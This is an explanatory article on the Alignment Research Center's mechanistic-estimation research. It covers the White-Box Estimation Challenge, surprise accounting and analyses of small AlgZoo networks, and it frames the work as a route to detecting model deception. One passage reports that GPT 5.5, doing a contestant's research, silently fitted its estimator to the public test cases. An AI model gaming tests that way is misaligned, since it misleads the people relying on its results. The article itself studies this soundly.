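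In Matolcsi's account, ARC at that time hoped to find a loss function that measured the quality of an explanation, and didn't intend to draw a sharp line between what counts as an explanation and what doesn't. An optimisation process would then use a limited amount of computation on whatever mattered most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a function. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning the theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would score better by most measures. But a search rewarded for finding it could use all its computation rediscovering physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

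ARC had been studying small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, partly to avoid this problem. The inputs in these tasks are formally defined, so in principle everything has an explanation. Matolcsi supported this work as a warm-up but feared that it would avoid the hardest questions. In the discussion that followed, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data, but still expected the problem to become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

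One suggestion was to make the whole question formal by generating the inputs with another neural network, fed with random numbers. The objection was that this generator must have learned from real data, so anyone explaining its behaviour would face the same brute facts.

Christiano answered Matolcsi in 2026, after the return to ARC he announced in *returning to arc*. He agreed that ARC's earlier position had been worrying. ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano asked why a researcher who could accept that as a brute fact couldn't also accept that the model tells the truth.

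He now holds that ARC must explain everything in a purely computational system, and can accept brute facts only where data come from an unknown distribution. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the programs playing, so it needs an explanation. If a model becomes 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent when it loses its queen, a mechanistic estimator should be able to predict that figure.

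Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs a loss function to decide which parts of a model to explain. The advice should describe all the structure that the model learned, and the estimator can work out the unstructured details itself. The estimator may need additional advice to answer an unusually specific question.

Christiano would prefer explanations to use simple facts about the world. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple regularity that takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. The data could in theory come from a process that discards every input on which the model would misbehave, but Christiano says no machine-learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. He hopes to learn a very large collection of simple facts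 about the data and derive the model's performance from them.

This reply means that a researcher can't leave a pattern in a chess program or a sorting network unexplained by calling it an empirical regularity, or treat good behaviour in tests as an axiom. Christiano adds that if ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, it won't be able to blame brute facts, which makes ARC's claims easier to refute.

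The reply is less clear about systems that combine computation with data. Christiano says the explanation of an AI agent will need facts about its surroundings, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. But a calculator is itself a computational system, so under his main rule its accuracy should have an explanation. Whether the accuracy can be taken as a given may depend on whether the researcher has the calculator's code, but Christiano does not say.

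Measurements inside the model are even harder to judge. Christiano plans to learn facts about the environment by predicting "various intermediate quantities" as well as the raw data. Suppose two neurons are active together on 100 real prompts. The cause may be in the world, if one neuron detects "Barack" and the other "Obama", or in the network, if both neurons copy an earlier one. The 100 prompts alone can't distinguish these explanations, and Winer's rule forbids inferring from them that the neurons are correlated in general. An acceptable method would have to learn how often the words occur together, then use the weights to work out what the neurons do.

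That suggests a practical check, though ARC has not published it. It should be possible to state and measure a fact about nature without running the model. The share of prompts that ask for homework help and the frequency of "Obama" after "Barack" both meet this condition, but the model's rate of good behaviour does not. The check becomes unreliable when the model influences its own inputs, because facts about those inputs then depend partly on the model.

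Preferring simple facts also doesn't settle how simple a fact must be. Christiano says he doesn't need to draw a line, and he gives no measure of simplicity that would do so, but someone judging a finished explanation needs to know whether a moderately complicated fact is acceptable. He also concedes that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to model, and that separating "learning about the data distribution" from "testing computational machinery" will take real work.

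Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond to Christiano's update. ARC has not tested the proposal on real data, and Winer says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about such data. Christiano expects to be able to test the proposal quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

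## A contest judged partly at discretion

In 2026, a contest gave outsiders a practical reason to work out what ARC means by "mechanistic". ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offered more than $150,000 for better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks. Most of the money was for accuracy, whatever the method. ARC set aside $30,000 to award at its discretion and told contestants it was most interested in mechanistic methods.

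### The leaderboard

The task comes from the May 2026 paper on wide random MLPs. Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every unit in the last layer, over normally distributed inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give these terms:

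| Round | Network | Operations allowed per network | Prizes for score | Prize for algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 wide, 8 deep | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None | None |
| Phase 1, to 31 July | 256 wide, 32 deep | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2, to 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 deep | 2.2 × 10¹² | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 | $20,000 |

In every round, the compute budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. In Phase 1, the organisers used about 15,000 times as much compute for each reference answer, or roughly a billion runs.

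The score, which contestants try to make as low as possible, is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation that the program used and B is the budget. A program that uses a quarter of its budget has its error multiplied by 0.25, and the discount stops at 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

For an ordinary sampler, the number of samples cancels out of this formula. If one run has variance V and takes c operations, then n runs have an error of V/n and take cn operations, so the score is Vc/B for any n above the discount limit. Contestant 01-1 checked this by increasing the samples eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768, and the error fell by a factor of 7.7. A sampler can therefore improve its score only by reducing the variance or the number of operations per run.

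AIcrowd allowed sampling, white-box estimation and mixtures of the two, so entries could be scored without deciding whether they were mechanistic. But the organisers had to decide what counted as computation, because contestants found operations that the counting software missed. In AIcrowd's *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, the organisers say they prefer to correct such gaps and apply the correction to every affected entry. They treat deliberately bypassing the counter separately, as a matter of prize eligibility. For Phase 2, they required all computation to go through the counter.

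The organizers also had to guard against programs tuned to the test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether entries could overfit to the 50 public networks, and AIcrowd replied that it would decide the prizes by re-running each team's chosen programs on new networks. Disputes like these can be settled by changing the software or the test set and scoring everyone again, but ARC has no software that measures how mechanistic a method is.

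### What ARC's judges look for

ARC published guidelines instead of a formula for the two algorithmic prizes. It would choose, at its discretion, the method that most improved its understanding of white-box estimation for random MLPs. The judges would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries. They would then reward the entry whose new "mechanistic" ideas improved most on previously known methods.

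ARC is less interested in entries that use heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants, careful performance optimisation or "opaque LLM-optimized code". It is still interested in a clever sampling method if the method relies on an interesting observation about structure, and in code written by a language model if people can decipher it.

These are preferences, which the judges can weigh against each other. An entry that breaks Winer's rule against generalising from samples could still win if its structural idea was good enough, and one that follows the rule could lose because its idea was old or its score was poor. We could therefore learn little from who won about what ARC counts as a mechanistic explanation.

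The guidelines refer contestants to two posts by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for the meaning of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* gives no formal definition. The other post, a summary of the May paper, describes estimates produced "mechanistically", without running the model even once. ARC also accepts some estimators that run the computation on chosen inputs, but a contestant could easily take the summary's description as the definition.

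ARC says that a write-up greatly increases an entry's chance of a prize, and AIcrowd made one compulsory for the algorithmic prizes. The write-up has to explain how the method works and how the contestant developed it. That history can show whether the contestant derived a constant or fitted it.

Contestants may use language models as much as they like, but they must disclose how they used them. If they don't know why their code works, they should label their explanation as guesswork. ARC warns that dubious claims made without hedging will make its judges sceptical of the rest of the entry and may lead them to skip it.

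The write-up by 01-1 shows why the disclosure is useful. Language models did almost all the research for this entry. When the score improved suddenly during the warm-up, 01-1 asked a second model to check the work of the first, GPT 5.5, and it found that GPT 5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. Without that check, a judge could have mistaken the improvement for a discovery about networks. The write-up separates 01-1's text from Claude's, which includes a list of 69 rejected ideas and advice to treat its figures as unverified.

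### Which methods led

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms for this task to be mechanistic. The warm-up seemed to partly support this. The leading entries were variants of third-order cumulant propagation, but they passed the cumulants to learned networks, which are fitted to examples.

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1, where the networks had four times as many layers, tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that they started with an analytic estimator and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 entrants and surveyed the published write-ups in August, puts the score of pure sampling at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

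Entries that combined sampling with structure did better still. In *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, Liston describes a program that runs several thousand inputs and compares their average activations at layer 22 with an estimate from cumulant propagation. The difference shows part of the sampling error. The program carries 0.6 of this difference forward to the last layer and subtracts the result from the sample average, for a score of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. As Liston says, Monte Carlo remains the final estimator, so the method fails Winer's rule, even though its correction relies on the weights.

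Other teams averaged over 66,048 evenly spread directions, called a Kerdock design, instead of random inputs. They could do this because every activation in a ReLU network without bias terms scales in proportion to the input's length, so it is enough to average over directions and adjust for length. That simplification is deductive, but the averaging is not, because it assumes without proof that the chosen directions represent all the others.

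Better formulas might not have been enough to win Phase 1. *Measuring the ceiling of a method class* describes a way to check this by replacing one of an estimator's internal quantities with its true value and measuring the improvement. An idea that works only by estimating that quantity better can't gain more than this. From such a measurement, jamesrahenry reports that a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have placed about fifth.

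ARC and AIcrowd then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 to 1/64. For K = 3, the (L/n)ᴷ conjecture by Wu and colleagues predicts that this makes the error 512 times smaller. Sampling gained nothing comparable, because the budget still allowed about 65,000 runs.

The effect was large. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that by September their own entry, which used no sampling, had scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The entry ranked about tenth. The leaders had not published their methods, so 504aldo could only guess at them.

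The leaderboard did not need a definition of "mechanistic", but its results depended on the network, which ARC chose with mechanistic methods in mind. The choice is defensible, since ARC's theory is about wide networks and the shape was the same for everyone. But it means the contest shows that cumulant methods beat sampling on networks like those in Phase 2, but not on networks like those in Phase 1.

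The organisers appear not to have announced the prizewinners of either phase by early December 2026, though one contestant had expected the announcement on 15 November. ARC has therefore given no public reasons for choosing one method over another. The public scores are provisional. According to jamesrahenry, two entries at the top of the Phase 1 board had scores a thousand times better than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed them.

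### Contestants classify their own work

Without ARC's verdicts, the best evidence of how outsiders understand the word is what contestants wrote about their own entries. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries. One modifies the projection step of cumulant propagation and scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, worse than pure sampling. The other mixes analytic and quasi-Monte Carlo methods and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better than the first.

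Team Puffi called its first entry mechanistic and submitted it for the algorithmic prize, and described its second as a submission for the score. This distinction agrees with ARC's treatment of quasi-Monte Carlo as sampling. But the team admits to "some fitting" in the mechanistic entry and defends it by comparison with physics, where researchers sometimes absorb a complex process into a coefficient. ARC's judges may be stricter about the fitting.

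*Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* is a simpler case. It multiplies the output of covariance propagation by about 0.992, which cuts the error roughly threefold without adding compute. A second team found almost the same number, and jamesrahenry says that nobody has been able to derive it. This agreement is good evidence that the correction works on this kind of network, but without a derivation it still fails Winer's rule.

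The entry by 504aldo is harder to judge. It tracks cumulants up to the third order, and adding the fourth in full would have used almost the whole budget. But 504aldo calculated the fourth-order terms for eight public networks and noticed that, at each layer, an important part of them was roughly a fixed multiple of the covariance. Using one multiplier per layer halved the error without using more of the budget.

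The program never runs the network, so it passes the quick check for sampling. But it takes multipliers fitted to eight networks and applies them to others, and 504aldo says that why the pattern exists is "an open question". Under the five-step test, applying the multipliers to other networks is an inductive step, even though every quantity in the fit came from a mechanistic calculation.

In the estimator's favor, raising or lowering all the multipliers by 10% changes the score by no more than 2.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on fine tuning. A judge could see the pattern as a new mechanistic idea that still needs a proof, and ARC might well want to reward it. A judge who applied Winer's rule strictly would reject the estimator until there was a proof. The write-up lists every fitted constant and where it came from, so these judges could agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts.

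### Would independent judges agree?

Hilton's 2025 statement that very few edge cases remained was about judgements inside ARC. David Matolcsi's experience suggests ARC's ideas are hard to pass on. He worked there from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to write public accounts of the research. He kept putting this off because he could not present ARC's plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of them.

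The two reports are compatible. Hilton was discussing whether particular methods are mechanistic, and Matolcsi was discussing the whole research plan. Someone might sort methods reliably without being able to explain the plan, much as a native speaker recognises an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule. Matolcsi also left before the matching sampling principle made the goal more concrete. In June 2026, Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from Matolcsi's account.

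Even so, Matolcsi had more than a year of daily contact with the people whose judgement he was trying to reproduce, while a contestant has a page of guidelines and a few posts. If ARC's judgement is a skill that people learn by having their mistakes corrected, Hilton may be right about ARC and outsiders may still be unable to apply the test.

Some questions can be settled without agreeing on what "mechanistic" means. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a stronger form of ARC's conjecture, which says that some "mechanistic" estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. They still put the word in quotation marks. In principle, a disproof can avoid the definition by showing that no algorithm is fast enough, but deciding whether a particular algorithm qualifies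 depends on what the word means.

ARC could measure how often judges agree by taking about 30 write-ups, removing the scores and names, and asking several of its researchers to independently mark each method as mechanistic or not. Outsiders who had read only ARC's public posts would mark the same set. Each judge would also name the step that decided their verdict, since two people can reject a method for incompatible reasons.

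The share of matching verdicts would need a correction for chance. If two judges each pass 80% of the methods at random, they will agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 84% would then be halfway between chance and perfect agreement, or 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, the usual scale.

The set should contain many mixed methods, because nearly everyone can classify plain sampling. The contest had many such entries. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes a Phase 2 entry that takes 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that samples the first 31 layers and uses formulas and a trained correction for the last layer.

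Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind. The contestants' descriptions of their own work are weaker evidence. They mostly match ARC's view of sampling, but ARC had said in the announcement that "mechanistic" meant avoiding sampling, and there was prize money for fitting that description. Contestants disclosed what they had done with fitted constants and left ARC to judge it.

AIcrowd has promised a report on the results with a taxonomy of the submitted methods. If the report lists the entries ARC considers mechanistic, outsiders could classify the public write-ups before reading it and then compare their answers with ARC's.

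## Scoring what an explanation achieves

AIcrowd's leaderboard scored every estimator, mechanistic or not, whereas ARC grades only estimates it has accepted as mechanistic. Acceptance alone doesn't mean much, since even guessing 10% for a network that chooses between ten numbers qualifies. ARC grades accepted estimates by their mean squared error for a given amount of computation and by surprise accounting, which is a count in bits. It has used both measures on its AlgoZoo networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

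### Error for a given amount of computation

The error measure compares an estimate's error with that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The 432-parameter AlgZoo network is right 95.3% of the time, so the result of a single run has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, and the average of N runs has a mean squared error of 0.045/N. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. To match sampling, an estimator that uses 29 million multiplications needs a mean squared error of 0.0000045.

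Testing a method on a single network isn't enough to show that it works, because the estimate might be close by chance. A program that always returned 0.953 would look perfect. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Retraining the network from different random seeds would be a better test but takes more compute. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same design for this purpose.

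The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted this measure along with the matching sampling principle, and the measure has already affected its research. Cumulant propagation dates from 2022, but ARC says it found the details that make the method accurate on random networks only because it was trying to beat sampling.

### Counting surprise in bits

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed grading an explanation by adding two amounts:

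total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of times something in it "just worked out" for no stated reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

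| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per input.

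The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which makes the halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the first layer and shrinks by half at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE only to 78.1%. Checking the 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits, so the total hardly changes. The large gain comes from the last row. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE.

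ARC says an explanation achieves "full understanding" if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for example, applies about ten bits of optimisation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it to get the bottom half. That fixed 22 two-way choices in the bottom half, and making the final gate an OR fixed one more, for a total of 23 bits of selection. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits, so there is no reason to look for a better one.

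The same comparison can show that a dull explanation is good enough. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table adequately explains its behaviour, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

The totals depend on what counts as a typical circuit. Noticing that the final gate is OR adds one bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. If all 16 functions of two bits were equally likely, it would add four bits. For a real network, someone has to choose this reference class, and surprise accounting has no rule for choosing it.

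### Ten parameters

ARC has studied one AlgZoo family more than the others. Its networks read a sequence of numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and must give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which take in one number at a time and update a set of hidden units after each:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t).

The hidden units start at zero. After the last number, a final matrix W_oh converts their values into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

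The smallest network ARC analyses has two hidden units and ten parameters. It takes two numbers as input, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows what the trained one approximates. One hidden unit adds each new number and the other subtracts it. The matrix W_hh has −1 on its diagonal and +1 elsewhere, so after both numbers the units hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The final matrix turns these into a score of x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the network always chooses the smaller number. With the inputs 3 and 5, the units go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network chooses the 3.

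In the trained network, the weights have the same signs, but their sizes are less regular. ARC rescales the hidden units, which doesn't change the outputs, and then studies Δ, the second score minus the first. The network is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

1. The network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and Δ is linear within each wedge. The signs and rough sizes of the weights imply that there are six wedges, and that in each one Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.
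2. Four wedges lie away from the diagonal line x₀ = x₁. Checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each is enough to prove that Δ has the right sign there.
3. The other two wedges contain the diagonal. In these, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the line on which Δ changes sign almost coincides with the diagonal.

The network errs only in the two thin slivers between those lines. A slope that differs from 1 by 1/2,048 tilts the line by half that much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Pairs of standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

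1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. It also passes the working test easily, since no step relies on an observed output.

The surprise comes from what ARC had to check along the way:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits.
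- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges: 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the two diagonal wedges, at 11 bits each: 22 bits.

These add up to 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains given the explanation. The second item could arguably be left out. Only one hidden unit is active in each outer wedge, so the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one entry of W_hh, and the first item already covers how that entry's size compares with 1. Leaving out the second item reduces the total to 36 bits.

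A total of 40 bits is equivalent to selecting one network from about a trillion random candidates. ARC considers that plausible, because training probably had to tune the diagonal wedges to make their coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure how much optimisation took place, but concludes from this argument that it can be "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding.

### Why checking every region stops working

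ARC calls this analysis "brute force" because it goes through the linear regions almost one by one. This takes little work with six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and an RNN becomes one layer deeper with each number in its input.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers. If each weight takes 32 bits, the network contains 13,824 bits, and the optimisation that selected it can't have exceeded that. Even if the number of regions only tripled with each number read, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, regions after ten numbers, and checking them at one bit each would take over four times that limit.

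Such a check would still be mechanistic, and its estimate of the accuracy could be exact. But it would not provide full understanding, because it treats something that training must have produced with far fewer choices as tens of thousands of separate coincidences. The exponential growth would also make it too slow to compete with sampling for any reasonable amount of compute.

The 32-parameter network lies between these cases. It has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found that a fully brute-force explanation was already inadequate, and used approximate symmetries to shorten it. If two regions are near mirror images, one check can cover both, which takes less computation and fewer bits. The circuit's two halves allowed the same kind of saving, but their symmetry was exact. When the symmetry is only approximate, the estimator has to account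 for the mismatch or its estimate will have some error.

ARC derived two estimates for this network, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. On noisy copies of the weights, both roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but is less sure than it is for the ten-parameter network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

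### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

For the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for hidden units with a recognisable job. Units 2 and 4 form a small circuit that receives almost nothing from the other units. When the network reads a number x, they change approximately as follows:

new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Suppose the sequence begins 2, 1, 5. Units 2 and 4 hold (0, 2) after the 2, (2, 0) after the 1, and (2, 3) after the 5. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. ARC proves this by mathematical induction, using the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

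Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 holds the same quantity with the second-latest number left out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. If the next number in the example is 4, unit 7 holds 5 − 4 = 1. Unit 6 holds 4 − 4 = 0, because its maximum leaves out the 5, which was the largest number.

These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network that is right 99% of the time. That network needs 22 hidden units, while the trained one has only 16.

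ARC calls this explanation incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, though many researchers would accept it as an explanation of how the network works. The analysis covers five hidden units, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained units to units in its hand-built network. Every description of a unit is also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated units, and ARC hasn't worked out how the errors combine.

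The hand-built network leaves much about the trained one unexplained. As an estimate for the trained network, its 99% would be off by 3.7 percentage points, and about 33 random runs would give an equally good estimate. The estimate would also stay at 99% if someone added noise to the trained weights, because it doesn't depend on them.

ARC expects that a competitive estimate would have to combine this kind of analysis with the symmetry-based checking from the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm instead of by hand. Cumulant propagation can't simply replace this work, because its guarantees are for random MLPs. In ARC's 2025 post, Neyman and colleagues expected even random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs, because an RNN reuses the same weights at every step, which lets more structure arise. In the comments on *returning to arc* in August 2026, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo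 models "would be a huge milestone".

### Attempts by outsiders

ARC posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling gives with the same amount of computation. Several people have responded in comments on ARC's posts.

One reader of the AlgZoo post studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals they receive from the hidden layer are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the signals, though nearer 95% for some subsets. But the reader fitted it to recorded activations and had only a partial account of how the network's weights produce the pattern. The reader did not examine the other units or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.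 The formula also gives no figure for the network's accuracy.

Martin Keane found that removing almost any hidden unit greatly reduces accuracy, so an explanation can't ignore many of them. The hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the final matrix converts the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

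Much of Keane's argument came from watching the network run. Someone replied asking Keane to turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Given that pattern, every step is linear, and the steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. The code is public.

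This is a derivation if the on-off patterns come from the weights, as the matrices do. If Keane recorded the patterns on some inputs and assumed they hold for the rest, that step is inductive. Keane calls the patterns "quite stable", which is not a proof that they hold for every input.

Another of Keane's findings suggests a more basic problem. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The other eight inputs must therefore cause all of the errors, but the published formula for the final state includes only the two largest. Even if the formula is exactly right for these simplified sequences, it would give an accuracy estimate of 100%, and about 20 random runs would give an equally good estimate. Keane reported no accuracy figure and was unsure about having followed the brief.

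A commenter on *returning to arc* made the boldest claim, describing a tool called ATLAS that is said to compute the accuracy exactly from the weights, with nothing fitted. According to a summary written by the AI model Fable, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate, and adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019. The summary also reports that Monte Carlo gives the same six digits, with a residual of zero.

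The repository is private. The commenter cites possible misuse and offers access to ARC's staff, so for everyone else this is a claim without evidence. The perfect agreement is also hard to interpret. Two independent figures would normally differ by the sampling error, and reducing that error to half a unit in the sixth decimal place would take about 180 billion runs. That many runs is possible for such a small network. But the residual would also be zero if the tool ran the network on a sample, sorted the errors by which ranks the network had confused, and added them up again. The sum would then match the sample even if nobody understood the network. Readers need the code to tell which of these happened.

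### Defining an explanation by what it can do

ARC now uses the same standard to define explanations as well as grade them. It says that for a model trained to optimise a particular loss, an explanation "amounts to a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss". The running maxima in the 432-parameter network don't meet this definition, however much a person learns from them. ARC accepts this, and says that its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps isn't "interpretability".

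Hilton explained this choice in the 2025 talk. ARC had previously tried to state what an explanation must satisfy in terms of bits of surprise. It made some progress, but always found it confusing to work out why any particular requirement was necessary. Estimates have an obvious purpose. If an explanation can't support them, Hilton asked, "then what is it useful for?" ARC adds that error is easier to work with than surprise, bears more directly on estimating rare catastrophes, and is generally a less demanding standard, since matching sampling should be easier than full understanding.

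In 2024, ARC planned to give an explanation adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimise its total surprise, as measured by surprise accounting, while the model trained. That would require a reliable way to count the bits, but even for ten parameters the count depends on whether two checks duplicate each other. Mean squared error doesn't require that judgement, so two laboratories that test the same program on the same noisy networks should get the same score.

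A definition based on one number could still be too narrow, because someone might estimate a model's average accuracy well without knowing anything about where it fails. The analysis of the ten-parameter network does better because it locates the errors in two slivers along the diagonal. ARC responds by asking for more estimates, and ultimately for estimates of any quantity of interest. Christiano says in the comments on *returning to arc* that an explanation should answer a range of questions that would be easy for someone who understood the model. It should even help to find inputs that make the model fail, by identifying the assumptions the model's performance depends on and then violating them.

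However, asking more questions doesn't remove the need for the word "mechanistic", because sampling can answer any question whose answer is an average. It can achieve a low error without explaining anything.

Surprise accounting counts every lucky check against an explanation, but how surprising a result is depends on how the observer reasons. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the gates in ARC's circuit watches it output TRUE on 256 inputs in a row. The observer uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for inductive reasoning, which puts the chance of another TRUE after k in a row at (k + 1)/(k + 2). The first TRUE has a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the last 256/257. The product of these probabilities is 1/257, so the total surprise is log₂ 257, or about 8 bits.

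That is far below both the 23 bits of the true explanation and the 23 bits of optimisation, so under a literal reading of the definition, the observer fully understands the circuit. ARC assigns 256 bits to someone with no explanation because it assumes that seeing one output doesn't change what to expect of the next. The ban on inductive reasoning is therefore already part of how ARC counts.

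## Definitions built on causes and on proofs

Some other researchers require a mechanistic explanation to describe the causes at work inside a network, and others require it to support a proof about the network's behaviour. Neither kind of definition mentions inductive reasoning. Outsiders can check more of the requirements in these definitions than in ARC's, though each definition still leaves something to judgement.

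### Organised parts and activities

The causal definitions come from the philosophy of science. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. To explain how one nerve cell signals to another, a biologist names the parts (vesicles, transmitter molecules, receptors), says what each does, and shows how their arrangement leads from an electrical impulse to the next cell's response.

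In a neural network, the units are the parts, and their activities are multiplying, adding and applying ReLUs. A printout of the weights describes this perfectly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers already know, in a sense, every low-level causal fact about a network. An explanation therefore has to pick out the parts that matter.

Craver's 2007 test for this is mutual manipulability, under which a part is relevant to a phenomenon if changing either one changes the other. Brain researchers might damage a region and see whether memory suffers, then set a memory task and see whether the region becomes active. In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite a unit and watch the output, then change the input and watch the unit.

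Philosophers dispute whether this identifies the right parts. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can change a phenomenon separately from its parts, because the phenomenon consists of them. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that the relevant parts are those on a causal path between the mechanism's input and output.

In a neural network, whether a unit counts as causally relevant can depend on which changes the researcher tries. For example, suppose two units both hold ReLU(x) and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so neither seems relevant, yet removing both destroys the output. Raising the value of just one unit also changes the output.

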